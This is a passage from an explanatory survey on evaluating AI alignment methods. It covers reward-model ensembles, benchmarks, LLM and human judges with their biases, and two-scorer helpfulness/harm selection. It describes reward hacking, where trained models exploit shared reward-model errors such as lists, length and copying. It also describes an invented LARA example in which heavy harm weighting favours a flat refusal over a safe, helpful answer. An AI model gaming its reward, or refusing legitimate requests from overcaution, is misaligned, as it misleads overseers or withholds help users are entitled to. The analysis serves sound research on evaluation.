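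### What ensembles fix and what they miss

If reward models make different mistakes, combining them should help. When one of five models wrongly gives an off-topic answer a high score, the other four can pull the average down. Such a group is called an ensemble, and it can also use the median, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models.

Some of these rules need an extra step because the level of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. The lowest of five raw scores may come from the model whose scores are generally lowest. To correct for this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty during training that pushes the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. The plain mean usually did about as well as any other rule.

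They compared ensembles of five reward models that differed in pretraining seed with ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning seed. The table gives win rates over the base model for the largest guides, using the mean score.

| Guide | Summaries, best-of-64 | Helpful dialogue, best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Ensemble, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
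| Ensemble, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data. Because its errors might match the guides', the team also used PaLM 2-L, which had not been trained on those labels. In PaLM 2-L's evaluation, single reward models were again worse on both tasks, and varying the pretraining again helped on summaries. The two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on dialogue, so the last 1.1 points in the table are doubtful.

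The two judges differed more when Eisenstein and colleagues used the reward models for reinforcement learning. With PaLM 2-L as the judge, the win rate fell in more cases as the model drifted further from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that a judge can overestimate progress if it learned from the same preferences as the guide. InfAlign's judge and guide did learn from the same preferences, and the judge's 77% accuracy doesn't rule out this problem.

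Ensembles also failed when all their members made the same mistake. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble with varied pretraining, about half of the dialogue responses contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the training data. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they copied from the post. The labels slightly favoured longer summaries and more copying, but not lists. Counting features in the labels therefore may not reveal an error that all the members share.

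Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty about responses like those in the training data, but that their members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on unfamiliar ones. Their agreement then looks like confidence. With the smallest guiding reward models, halving the KL penalty lowered the larger T5 judge's mean score on dialogue from 1.75 to 1.22 for the ensemble with varied pretraining, and from 1.03 to −0.35 for single reward models. The ensemble therefore reduced the decline considerably but did not prevent it.

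Pretraining five models takes a lot of computation. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on reward hacking, describes ensembles that need less, including several scoring layers on one shared model and several small sets of add-on weights. These ensembles all use the same pretrained model, but the T5 results suggest that the pretrained model is the part most worth varying.

### What reward-model benchmarks test

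A reward model's accuracy is easier to measure than its independence from the model it checks. RewardBench, the most widely used test of reward models, checks whether they score a better response above a worse one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts. About 70% of them came from previously unpublished, real conversations with language models, so reward models were unlikely to have trained on them. For most prompts, a reward model must pick the one right response out of four.

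| Subject | Prompts | How the team separated right from wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree on whether a response was accurate; some wrong ones came from a model told to add subtle errors |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Maths | 183 | A majority vote over answers, then a manual check |
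| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied rules about when to comply, then people checked |
| Focus | 495 | A model answered a slightly altered question to produce off-topic responses |
| Ties | 102 | People checked questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow |

Reward models score about 20 points lower on average on the new benchmark than on the first RewardBench. The new format probably explains much of the drop, because a reward model that won each of three independent comparisons 90% of the time would beat all three wrong responses only 73% of the time. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later split the same items into pairs, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.1% right, compared with 79.5% in the original test. The two tests also average their results differently, but the gap suggests that comparing scores across formats can mislead.

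To test whether RewardBench 2 predicts practical results, Malik and colleagues had one language model write 16 responses to each prompt from seven other tests, then had each of 113 reward models pick one response per prompt. Across the reward models, the average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the responses picked. This is strong evidence that the benchmark can identify which reward models pick good responses in best-of-16. But most of the seven tests covered maths, code, trivia or other questions with checkable answers, and none covered harmlessness.

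*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the dialogue tests. The team collected 3,197 real prompts covering 37 kinds of helpful task and 12 kinds of harmful request. GPT-4 scored responses from 14 language models, and the team used the scores to build pairs of responses and longer lists with a single winner. GPT-4's labels matched people's 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness, so the benchmark is fairly noisy.

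They then had reward models choose from five responses, ranked the models by the results, and compared that ranking with the benchmark's. The two rankings correlated positively on outside tests of both helpfulness and resistance to harmful requests, while the first RewardBench's ranking correlated poorly. Lists generally predicted the results better than pairs, which makes sense because best-of-N also involves picking one winner from a list.

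Zhou and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.57 between the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings of the top ten reward models, and infer that a reward model can hardly be good at both. Part of this negative correlation may come from looking only at the top ten, since a model that is weak at one task must be strong at the other to get in. Across all 19 models in their results, the two rankings on pairs correlate at about 0.69. Some models still have large gaps between the tasks, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came first on helpfulness lists with 70.5% but got only 51.8% on harmlessness lists. A judge therefore needs a separate accuracy figure for each task.

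### Why a benchmark can predict best-of-N but not training

Lai and colleagues found a case where benchmark scores did not predict a failure in training. They compared Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, with RRM-32B, a specialised one. Both served as generative reward models, which are language models that write an explanation and then name the better response. Each supplied the reward for training the same smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. On outside tests, the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

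The difference was in the explanations. In one example, a user says a presentation went terribly. The better response is sympathetic, but the reward model prefers it for its bullet points. The table shows how often each model chose correctly, and how often its correct choices came with an explanation that missed the real reason.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B, accuracy | RRM-32B, accuracy | Qwen3-14B, wrong reason | RRM-32B, wrong reason |
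|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, in pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues used for training, accuracy correlated only 0.22 to 0.38 with the training results. Counting a choice as accurate only if its explanation was also sound raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. These figures need some caution because they rest on a handful of reward models, several of which the team had trained to give sound explanations. Another Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote most of the reference explanations and also judged whether the reward models' explanations matched them. A written explanation may also not give the real reason for a choice.

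The low correlation for accuracy is also less surprising given that the reward models' accuracies on HelpSteer3 all lay between about 73% and 76%, a range too narrow to show much of a relationship. A high correlation was easier to get in the RewardBench 2 experiment, where the 113 reward models ranged from poor to excellent. A benchmark that is good at ruling out bad reward models can still be unable to rank the good ones.

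But selection differs from training because best-of-N can choose only from what the base model already writes. If a reward model overrates a phrase found in one response out of 1,000, best-of-16 will return that phrase at most 1.6% of the time. Reinforcement learning can reward the phrase repeatedly until nearly every response contains it. Selection limits common features less. If the base model writes lists 8% of the time and the reward model always scores lists highest, best-of-16 will return a list 74% of the time. The benchmark results for 5 or 16 candidates are therefore weak evidence about selection from thousands of candidates, or about guided decoding that makes a new choice at every block.

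Training also depends on how far apart the scores are, not only on their order. Dividing every score by 100 doesn't change which responses best-of-N picks, but reinforcement learning with a fixed KL penalty would then barely change the model. Malik and colleagues cite evidence that the spread of a reward model's scores affects training separately from its accuracy.

In their own 17 PPO runs, results also depended on how well the reward model matched the model being trained. When the match was good, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results. Results dropped sharply when the reward model had a different starting model or had learned from a different range of prompts, even if it scored near the top of the benchmark. They advise developers to copy a good reward model's recipe and apply it to their own model. This advice suits a reward model used to guide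 another model, but if it were used to judge that model's outputs, the same close relationship would make shared errors more likely.

### How accurate were the judges that papers used?

*Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) checked reward models that earlier alignment papers had used, often without reporting their accuracy. The team first cleaned the Anthropic dialogue data. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair four times. If it chose the same reply at least three times, the team kept the pair, even if GPT-4 disagreed with the original label. They removed pairs on which GPT-4's choices split two to two, along with empty replies, identical replies and pairs whose preferred reply was toxic.

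In the harmlessness test set, 39% of the pairs failed because of toxicity. This supports the manual audit by Chehbouni and colleagues, who judged 43.7% of preferred replies harmful. GPT-4 disagreed with the original label in 38% of the remaining harmlessness pairs and in 45% of one of the helpfulness sets, which was made of replies from Anthropic's later models.

"Cleaned" therefore largely means "relabelled by GPT-4". Four matching answers show that GPT-4 is consistent, but it could be consistently wrong. GPT-4 was also instructed to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally, whereas Anthropic's workers had judged one or the other, which probably explains some of the disagreements.

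The table shows how often reward models agreed with the new labels. The team then used four of these reward models to train Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, with PPO. People compared its replies with the preferred replies in the dataset, and the last two columns show how often they chose each.

| Reward model | Accuracy, harmless | Accuracy, helpful | Trained model wins | Dataset reply wins |
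|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 45.3% | 66.1% | – | – |
| Pythia-1.4B | 53.6% | 58.4% | – | – |
| Beaver-7B | 61.8% | 25.4% | 51% | 25% |
| Ziya-7B | 70.5% | 70.0% | 58% | 22% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 73.6% | 71.4% | 80% | 8% |
| Starling-7B | 75.8% | 79.5% | 80% | 2% |
| Starling-34B | 77.3% | 80.5% | – | – |

Earlier work used GPT-J as a judge, but it did worse than chance on harmlessness and its scores matched people's ratings poorly, so there is little reason to trust gains measured by those scores. Starling-34B's scores matched people's ratings reasonably well.

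More accurate reward models led to better trained models, but the size of the effect varied. Pythia-6.9B was only a few points more accurate than Ziya-7B, but the model trained with it had a win rate 22 points higher. The reward during training did not show which reward model was better, as expected when reward models score on different scales. It was highest with Beaver-7B, which produced the worst model, and lowest with Starling-7B, which produced the best.

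Beaver-7B's 25.4% is suspicious, because reversing all its choices would make it 74.6% accurate. On the first RewardBench it did well on chat (87.4%) and badly on safety (29.6%). Reversing its scores on the dialogue data would give the same pattern, so its scores may have been reversed in one of the tests. If so, Beaver-7B is weak evidence that a bad reward model produces a bad result, but the comparison among the other three would not be affected.

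### What rewording does to scores

High benchmark accuracy can also depend on superficial clues. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) changed the items in the original RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. For example, they paraphrased both responses, or added typing errors or quotation marks to them.

The clearest failure was in maths. Every correct answer in the original benchmark appeared in a box, and every wrong one followed an "Answer" heading. When the team swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, so some of its original accuracy had come from recognising the box. Among the seven reward models that give numerical scores, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

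Wu and colleagues then trained their own reward models to see whether they could fix this. An ordinary one scored 93.6% on the original chat items and 78.3% on the changed ones. Paraphrasing alone lowered its score by 5.0 points on chat and 11.8 on safety. Another version was trained with a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. Its score on the original chat items was slightly lower, at 90.5%, but fell only to 82.6% on the changed ones. It was also more robust to other changes it had never trained on.

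The more robust version of the reward model also led to better outputs, which won up to 59% of comparisons with those from the ordinary version. Llama 3 70B judged the comparisons, but it had also written the paraphrases used for training, so it wasn't fully independent either.

Researchers can test a reported gain the same way, by paraphrasing both the method's responses and the base model's and scoring them again. If most of the lead disappears, the judge's scores probably depended on wording. A language model may change the meaning when it paraphrases, so someone should read a sample of the paraphrases.

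### What a paper should report about its judge

Readers need to know which preference data the guiding and judging reward models were trained on, and who or what labelled it. Two different datasets can share a source of error. If GPT-4 labelled both, for example, both reward models may have learned GPT-4's preferences.

A paper should also name the pretrained models behind the guide, the judge and the base model. Changing the pretraining seed helps, but the models in the T5 ensembles still all gave high scores to long summaries and needless lists, so a model from a different developer is a safer choice.

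Neither fact proves that the errors are unrelated, but researchers who have human labels for some pairs can measure how often both models err on the same pair. Two reward models that are each 75% accurate would both be wrong on about 6% of pairs if their errors were independent, and on 25% if they always erred together. Difficult pairs will push the rate somewhat above 6% even for unrelated models. A rate near 25% would mean the judge's score adds almost no information to the guide's.

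The judge's accuracy should be measured on the outputs it compared, not on the original dataset. With human labels for 300 of those comparisons, the margin of error would be about five percentage points for a judge that is 75% accurate. The paper should report accuracy separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and for pairs that the method won and lost according to the human labels.

Eisenstein and colleagues' judge, PaLM 2-L, meets more of these conditions than InfAlign's does. It was not trained on the guides' preference data, and the guides came from a different model family. But the base model for dialogue was a smaller PaLM 2, from the same family as the judge, and the evidence for the judge's accuracy came from earlier studies of similar judges, not from human labels for these outputs.

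## Language models and people as judges: prompts, bias and agreement

Researchers can describe their standards to a language model in a prompt, whereas a reward model learns its standards from labels. This makes the language model easy to adapt to a new task, but the wording of the prompt can change the result, as Rafailov and colleagues found when they tested Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) on the Reddit summaries.

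### Two prompts and 25 volunteers

Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and wrote two prompts. In the simple prompt, they asked which summary better covered the most important points of the post. In the concise prompt, they added that a good summary leaves out irrelevant details and is "both precise and concise". They added this because GPT-4, given the simple prompt, chose long and repetitive summaries more often than people did.

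Twenty-five volunteers, mostly computer science students and recent graduates at Stanford, each compared 25 pairs of summaries to test which prompt came closer to human judgment. One summary in each pair came from a PPO model at its best setting. The other came from DPO, from a model with only supervised fine-tuning, or from the same PPO model with much more random sampling. Two volunteers judged each pair in the DPO and random-PPO comparisons, to measure how often people agreed. The table shows win rates against PPO at its best setting.

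| | DPO | Supervised model | PPO, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| GPT-4 agrees with people, simple prompt | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-4 agrees with people, concise prompt | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| People agree with each other | 65% | – | 87% |

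GPT-4 rated PPO above DPO with the simple prompt, but the concise prompt reversed that order and agreed with the human judges. The study had only 150 DPO pairs, so the seven-point shift between prompts is a net change of about ten pairs, and its exact size is uncertain. The human result has a margin of error of six to seven points, so DPO is only narrowly ahead.

The volunteers answered a question worded almost identically to the simple one, which didn't tell them to value concision. Yet their choices were closer to GPT-4's when it had been told to value concision. Giving people and a model the same instructions therefore doesn't ensure that they apply the same standard.

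GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, which is the usual defence of such judges. But on the DPO pairs, agreement was slightly higher with the simple prompt, even though GPT-4 picked the wrong winner with it. With that prompt, GPT-4 disagreed with the volunteer on 30 of every 100 judgments. DPO's win rate was 47% when GPT-4 judged and 58% when the volunteers did, so the volunteer must have chosen DPO in about 20 of those 30 cases and PPO in about 10. With the concise prompt there were 33 disagreements, but they split about 18 to 15, so they mostly cancelled out in the win rate.

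High agreement can also come from an easy comparison. In the last column, a judge that always chose PPO's best setting would have agreed with people 83% of the time, so GPT-4's 85% is less impressive than it looks. GPT-4 also underrated the supervised model by at least 11 points with either prompt.

Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main results, in which DPO beat the posters' own summaries 61% of the time and PPO 57%. It was sensible to choose the prompt whose judgments best matched people's, but testing that prompt against a new set of human judgments would have been fairer.

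Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) includes no human study of its dialogue prompt, which asked GPT-4 only which response was more helpful. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for a businessman's home address, and GPT-4 preferred a refusal because it respected privacy, although the prompt didn't mention harm. In another, a user asked for 7 plus 2. The DPO model answered nine, then rambled about an invented way to memorise numbers. GPT-4 chose the reference reply, "11", and called it accurate.

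### When the reward and the judge disagree

*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of fine-tuning a summariser and scored the results with both a reward model and GPT-4. The RED method rewards each token by the change in the reward model's score when that token is added, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives a single reward at the end of the text. The table shows results for LLaMA-7B on the Reddit summaries, with all win rates measured against the supervised model. RLOO is another reinforcement-learning algorithm.

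| Training | Mean reward | Win rate, reward model | GPT-4 wins | GPT-4 losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | −0.051 | – | – | – |
| DPO | −0.055 | 53.8% | 64.5% | 33.5% |
| RLOO with RED | 0.205 | 65.1% | 52.0% | 44.5% |
| PPO | 0.218 | 77.1% | 56.5% | 41.5% |
| PPO with RED | 0.222 | 80.8% | 65.5% | 32.5% |

PPO with RED had the highest mean reward and won 65.5% of GPT-4's comparisons. RLOO with RED had a mean reward only 0.017 lower but won 52%. GPT-4's percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 comparisons for each method. The margin of error for the gap would then be just under ten percentage points, so the 13.5-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

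Part of this mismatch comes from averaging. The reward model's win rates for the two summarisers differ by almost 16 points, in the same direction as GPT-4's. RLOO with RED probably made larger gains on fewer posts, which a mean can't show. A reader who saw only the mean rewards would wrongly conclude that the reward model had missed the difference.

The two judges' results for DPO are harder to reconcile. Its mean reward was no better than the supervised model's, yet GPT-4 preferred its summaries almost two to one. With the newer LLaMA 3 as the starting model, the reward model scored DPO's summaries higher on 60% of posts, while GPT-4 preferred the supervised model's on 58%. Li and colleagues conclude that DPO performed poorly and suggest low-quality preference data as a cause, but that conclusion depends on the judge and the starting model.

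Reward-model scores, GPT-4 judgments and human judgments all support the claim that PPO with RED improves on supervised training. When people chose the best of three summaries, they picked the one from PPO with RED 46.5% of the time, ordinary PPO's 36.5% and the supervised model's 10%. The claim that RED improves on ordinary PPO is weaker. In a direct comparison, GPT-4 preferred RED by 51.5% to 43.5%, a lead of 8 points with a margin of error of about 13. With LLaMA 3, the two methods had almost identical GPT-4 win rates against the supervised model.

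The same kind of gap appears in inference-time alignment. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) introduced AISP in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*. AISP adds random noise to the internal numbers the base model uses to calculate its token probabilities. For 32 rounds, it generates 32 responses with different noise and shifts the noise towards the versions that scored well. The researchers compared the highest-scoring response with best-of-1,024, which uses the same number of samples.

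The table shows four of the twelve settings, all guided by the reward model UltraRM. SHP is the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. The predicted preference is calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula, assuming the reward lead is the same on every prompt.

| Data and base model | AISP's reward lead | Predicted preference for AISP | GPT-4: AISP wins | Draws | AISP loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
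| SHP, Llama 3 8B | 0.99 | 73% | 51.3% | 6.7% | 42.0% |
| Anthropic, Llama 3 8B | 0.17 | 54% | 41.0% | 18.0% | 41.0% |
| Anthropic, Vicuna 7B | 0.22 | 55% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Anthropic, Gemma 3 4B | 0.42 | 60% | 44.0% | 19.3% | 36.7% |

The reward results support the claim that AISP finds higher-scoring text than best-of-N with the same number of samples. They don't establish the broader conclusion Kanai and colleagues draw, that AISP's responses are more helpful and harmless. In GPT-4 comparisons on the Anthropic data, AISP did better than best-of-N in three of six settings, tied in two and trailed by less than a point in the other. Each comparison used 100 randomly chosen pairs, averaged over three trials, so small differences are weak evidence that either method is better.

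Rafailov and colleagues had seen something similar with best-of-N. When GPT-4 was the judge, performance levelled off after roughly 64 to 128 samples on both summaries and dialogue, whereas the guide's score can only rise as samples are added.

### How prompts define the winner

Win rates on the Anthropic data can measure different things in different papers. For their own safety tests, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to give each response a single score from 1 to 10 for harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail, with harmlessness taking priority. Kanai and colleagues cite ARGS, which used a similar combined score, as a model for their GPT-4 comparison.

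*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) uses a much narrower judge prompt. The paper labels it "Helpfulness and Harmlessness", but the prompt instructs GPT-4.1 to compare the responses solely on how harmless and non-toxic they are, and it forbids ties. The paper's method, AdaSearch, uses blockwise selection with blocks of 32 tokens but draws more samples for the early blocks, which often determine whether a reply refuses or complies. One schedule tries 64, 32, 16 and 8 candidates for the four blocks, instead of 30 for each.

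Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Reply A says to follow the labels and never mix anything. Reply B explains that bleach gives off toxic gas when mixed with ammonia or acids, names some common products that contain them, and says what to do after breathing the fumes.

| Invented rating out of 10 | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 10 | 9 |
| Helpfulness | 3 | 9 |
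| Level of detail | 2 | 9 |
| Overall, harmlessness first | 5 | 9 |

With the combined prompt, B wins easily because both replies are safe and B is far more useful. With the harmlessness prompt, A wins because B mentions toxic gas and the judge has to pick one. If a fifth of the test prompts produced pairs like this, a method that wrote replies like A could have a win rate 20 points higher with the harmlessness prompt than with the combined one.

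Forbidding ties matters most when few replies are harmful, as with most of Anthropic's helpful conversations. If a method is less harmful than the base model on 20% of prompts, more harmful on 5% and no different on 75%, counting ties as half gives it a win rate of 57.5%. If the judge must instead break ties and does so by picking the more polished reply, the win rate rises to 70% when the method wrote that reply in two-thirds of the tied pairs. The extra 12.5 points come entirely from polish. In Kanai and colleagues' Vicuna comparison, which allowed draws, GPT-4 rated half of the pairs a draw. A prompt like Quamar and colleagues' would have turned all of those draws into wins and losses.

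The narrow question also limits what the paper's most striking result shows. Six small models using AdaSearch, and two fine-tuned versions of one of them, each beat Llama-405B, a model about 50 times their size, on at least 70% of prompts from the Anthropic data. Quamar and colleagues conclude that small models can match the alignment quality of much larger ones. But DeepSeek-7B won 51% of its comparisons with Llama-405B even without AdaSearch, so the test probably doesn't measure how useful the answers are.

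A combined score has the opposite weakness, because nobody can tell how the judge weighed its parts. One of Li and colleagues' models, trained with RLOO and RED, became less safe according to a separate harm model, which rated 37% of its replies safe, compared with 45% for the supervised model. GPT-4 had instructions to put harmlessness first, yet it preferred the RLOO and RED model in 30.5% of comparisons and the supervised model in 24.5%, with the rest tied. That lead is within the margin of error, but there is no sign of the expected penalty for less safe replies. Either GPT-4 gave harm too little weight or the harm model was wrong.

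A judge can also score each response on its own. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* used Gemini 2.5 Pro to do this on the Anthropic data, alongside pairwise comparisons. The base model averaged 8.03, ARGS 8.12 and best-of-64 8.67. The paper reports standard deviations for its reasoning and attack tests but not for these scores, so the difference between ARGS and the base model could easily be noise.

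### Order, length and family

A judge may favour whichever response it reads first, regardless of what the prompt asks for. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues measured this bias in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) by showing GPT-4 pairs of similar answers in both orders. It gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. It favoured whichever answer came first in 30% of cases and whichever came second in 5%. Later judges may do better, but the test is easy enough to repeat with any new one.

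Li and colleagues instruct GPT-4 not to let the order of the responses affect its judgment, but this can't guarantee that order has no effect. Rafailov and colleagues put the responses in random order, and Quamar and colleagues did so three times and averaged the results. Randomising stops either method from benefiting systematically, but it doesn't recover the information lost when the judge chooses by position. If a judge picks the first response on 30% of pairs regardless of content and is right about the rest, a method with a true win rate of 70% will appear to have 64%. Running every pair in both orders reveals which verdicts flip, and researchers usually count those as ties. The win rate is still 64%, but readers can see how many pairs the judge couldn't decide.

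Length is harder to deal with because a longer answer may really be better. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues tested the AlpacaEval benchmark by asking a GPT-4 model for concise or wordy answers. Its win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. They then used a regression to estimate the win rate for answers of equal length, which narrowed the range to 41.9%–51.6%.

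This adjustment, like the one in the original study of Reddit summaries, can't distinguish padding from useful detail. If a method's answers are longer because they include a warning that the base model omits, correcting for length removes some of the credit for that warning. It also leaves related biases in place, such as a preference for headings or a confident tone. Another remedy is to ask the judge for concision, which brought GPT-4's judgments closer to people's in Rafailov and colleagues' study but didn't make them fully match. For maths problems that both responses solve, Quamar and colleagues instead tell GPT-4.1 to strongly prefer the longer and more detailed solution, so part of any length bias in those results is deliberate.

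Same-family bias is a judge's preference for text from its own model or a related one. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and that Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, gave its own answers a win rate about 25% higher than people did. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the researchers considered their data too limited to establish the bias.

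In most inference-time experiments this bias partly cancels out, because the same base model writes both responses. It matters more when the responses come from different models, as in the comparison with Llama-405B. The usual correction is to use a judge from another developer, as the Gemini evaluation of Llama's responses did. That doesn't help if the training data already reflects the judge's preferences. Li and colleagues trained one of their reward models on Nectar, a dataset of responses ranked by GPT-4, and then had GPT-4 judge the results. Although the language model being judged was a LLaMA, it had learned to produce the kind of response that GPT-4 had ranked highly.

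### How far to trust a prompted judge

The strongest evidence for prompted judges is that they can agree with people at least as often as people agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of pairs when ties were left out, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. The questions covered writing, reasoning, maths and other subjects, so the result extends beyond summaries. In Rafailov and colleagues' DPO comparison, GPT-4 also agreed with volunteers at least as often as the volunteers agreed with each other on pairs that people found hard.

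Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) that researchers have adopted language models as judges faster than they have tested them. Their position paper challenges four assumptions: that language models can stand in for human judgment, that they are capable evaluators, that they make evaluation scalable, and that they save money. Its examples are summarisation, data annotation and safety alignment.

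The objection about human judgment is the most serious one for win rates. Agreement shows only that a judge's choices resemble those of certain people on certain pairs, not that those people were judging the right quality or that the resemblance will hold on text selected for its high reward. The simple GPT-4 prompt had 70% agreement and still put DPO behind PPO. However, a judge with known biases can still detect large differences. With either prompt, GPT-4 agreed with the volunteers by a wide margin that random sampling made PPO worse. The doubtful cases are leads of a few points, which are common in this field.

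### When people can settle a dispute

When two judges disagree about which outputs people prefer, human evaluation can settle the question. The human evaluators need to compare the outputs the judges disagreed about, without knowing which method wrote them, and answer a question that matches the claim. Rafailov and colleagues' study largely met these conditions. GPT-4 gave conflicting judgments of DPO and PPO under the study's two prompts, and the human volunteers preferred DPO's outputs.

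A smaller lead takes more pairs to detect. About 100 independent pairs are enough to detect a win rate of 65%, but a margin of error of two percentage points requires 2,400 pairs. Most human studies in this field are too small to rank two good methods.

More raters don't make up for too few prompts. Li and colleagues gave 20 people a ten-question questionnaire for each dataset, which produced 200 answers. If everyone saw the same ten posts, as the description suggests, the answers are good evidence of what people thought about those posts, but the margin of error for posts in general would be close to 30 percentage points if the raters mostly agreed. Giving each person different posts would have been more informative for the same effort.

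Expertise matters when the text doesn't contain what a rater needs to know. Students can judge a summary of a Reddit post because they can read the post, but they may not notice that a reply about drug interactions is wrong. They would then reward the more fluent answer, much as a language model might. For questions like that, a few specialists who check the facts are more useful than a large group of non-specialists.

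Instructions also affect what human agreement means. Li and colleagues asked both their raters and GPT-4 to judge summaries on conciseness, relevance and completeness. If both prefer the same summaries, the criteria are workable, but readers without these criteria might have cared about something else. Vague questions avoid this problem but lead to more disagreement. Rafailov and colleagues' volunteers agreed on only 65% of the DPO pairs, so any single verdict was unreliable, although the overall win rate was informative.

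Researchers can save effort by having people label mainly the pairs of responses on which two automatic judges disagree. People should also label a random sample of the pairs on which the judges agree, because two judges with the same bias can both prefer the worse response. When people disagree with one another, for instance over whether a blunt refusal is better than a cautious answer, the developer has to decide whose preference the system should follow.

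## Two scorers for helpfulness and harmlessness: constrained selection in 2026

A single score doesn't show how much helpfulness a method gave up for safety, or the reverse. Some researchers train one scorer for helpfulness and another for harm, and use both to choose a response. In 2026 one team used two scorers to keep average harm under a limit during best-of-N, and another showed how choosing with two scorers can return harmful responses more often as N grows. Both teams used data or models from a Peking University project.

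### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected answers to 16,851 questions, many of them adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming conversations. Workers first marked each answer safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, which include violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked the answers to each question separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, which produced 361,903 comparisons of each kind.

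The helpfulness ranking is independent of harm, so detailed instructions for making methamphetamine count as both very helpful and very harmful. This separation removes the contradiction in Anthropic's data, where the same reply could be preferred in a helpful conversation and rejected in a red-teaming one.

Workers agreed with each other on 82% of the safe-or-unsafe labels, but on only 62% of the helpfulness comparisons and 61% of the harmlessness comparisons. Chance agreement would be about 50% in each case.

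*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used labels of this kind to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost model learns from comparisons in the usual way, but its training loss has an extra term for each safe-or-unsafe label. For a response with cost c, this term is −log sigmoid(c) if the response is unsafe and −log sigmoid(−c) if it is safe. The term pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it, so zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe, whereas an ordinary reward model's scores have no such fixed point.

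The project's "unified" Beaver models, trained on data from three rounds of this work, agreed with 74.0% of the helpfulness comparisons and 70.4% of the harmlessness comparisons in a test set. The sign of the cost model's score classified 85.8% of responses correctly. Other researchers have nevertheless treated Beaver models' scores as ground truth. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), for example, used a released pair of the models to relabel data and then to judge the models trained on it.

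*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises the cost model for penalising certain terms regardless of context, and prints two safe responses that the model scored as unsafe. Two examples can't show how common the problem is, especially in a paper that proposes a rival cost model. But this kind of error would steer best-of-N selection away from safe answers that mention a dangerous subject.

### How LARA weighs harm against helpfulness

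LARA (Lagrangian Reward Augmentation), which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* introduced in July 2026, combines the two scores as

score = r − λc

where r is the helpfulness reward, c is the cost and λ sets how much the cost counts. (In earlier formulas λ set the strength of selection.) Any inference-time method can then use the combined score in place of an ordinary reward.

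Suppose a user asks how to get into a former partner's email account. The base model writes three responses, with these invented scores:

| Response | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 0.6 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: explains how to guess the security questions | 4.0 | 5 | 1.0 | −6.0 |
| B: declines, then explains how to recover shared photos and files legally | 2.5 | −2 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
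| C: "I can't help with that." | 0.5 | −5 | 3.5 | 10.5 |

Selecting by reward alone would return A. With λ = 0.6 the method returns B, and with λ = 2 it returns C. Both B and C have costs below zero, which counts as safe, but the formula keeps adding points as the cost falls further, so a large λ favours the flat refusal. The method returns B only if λ is between about 0.21 and 0.67.

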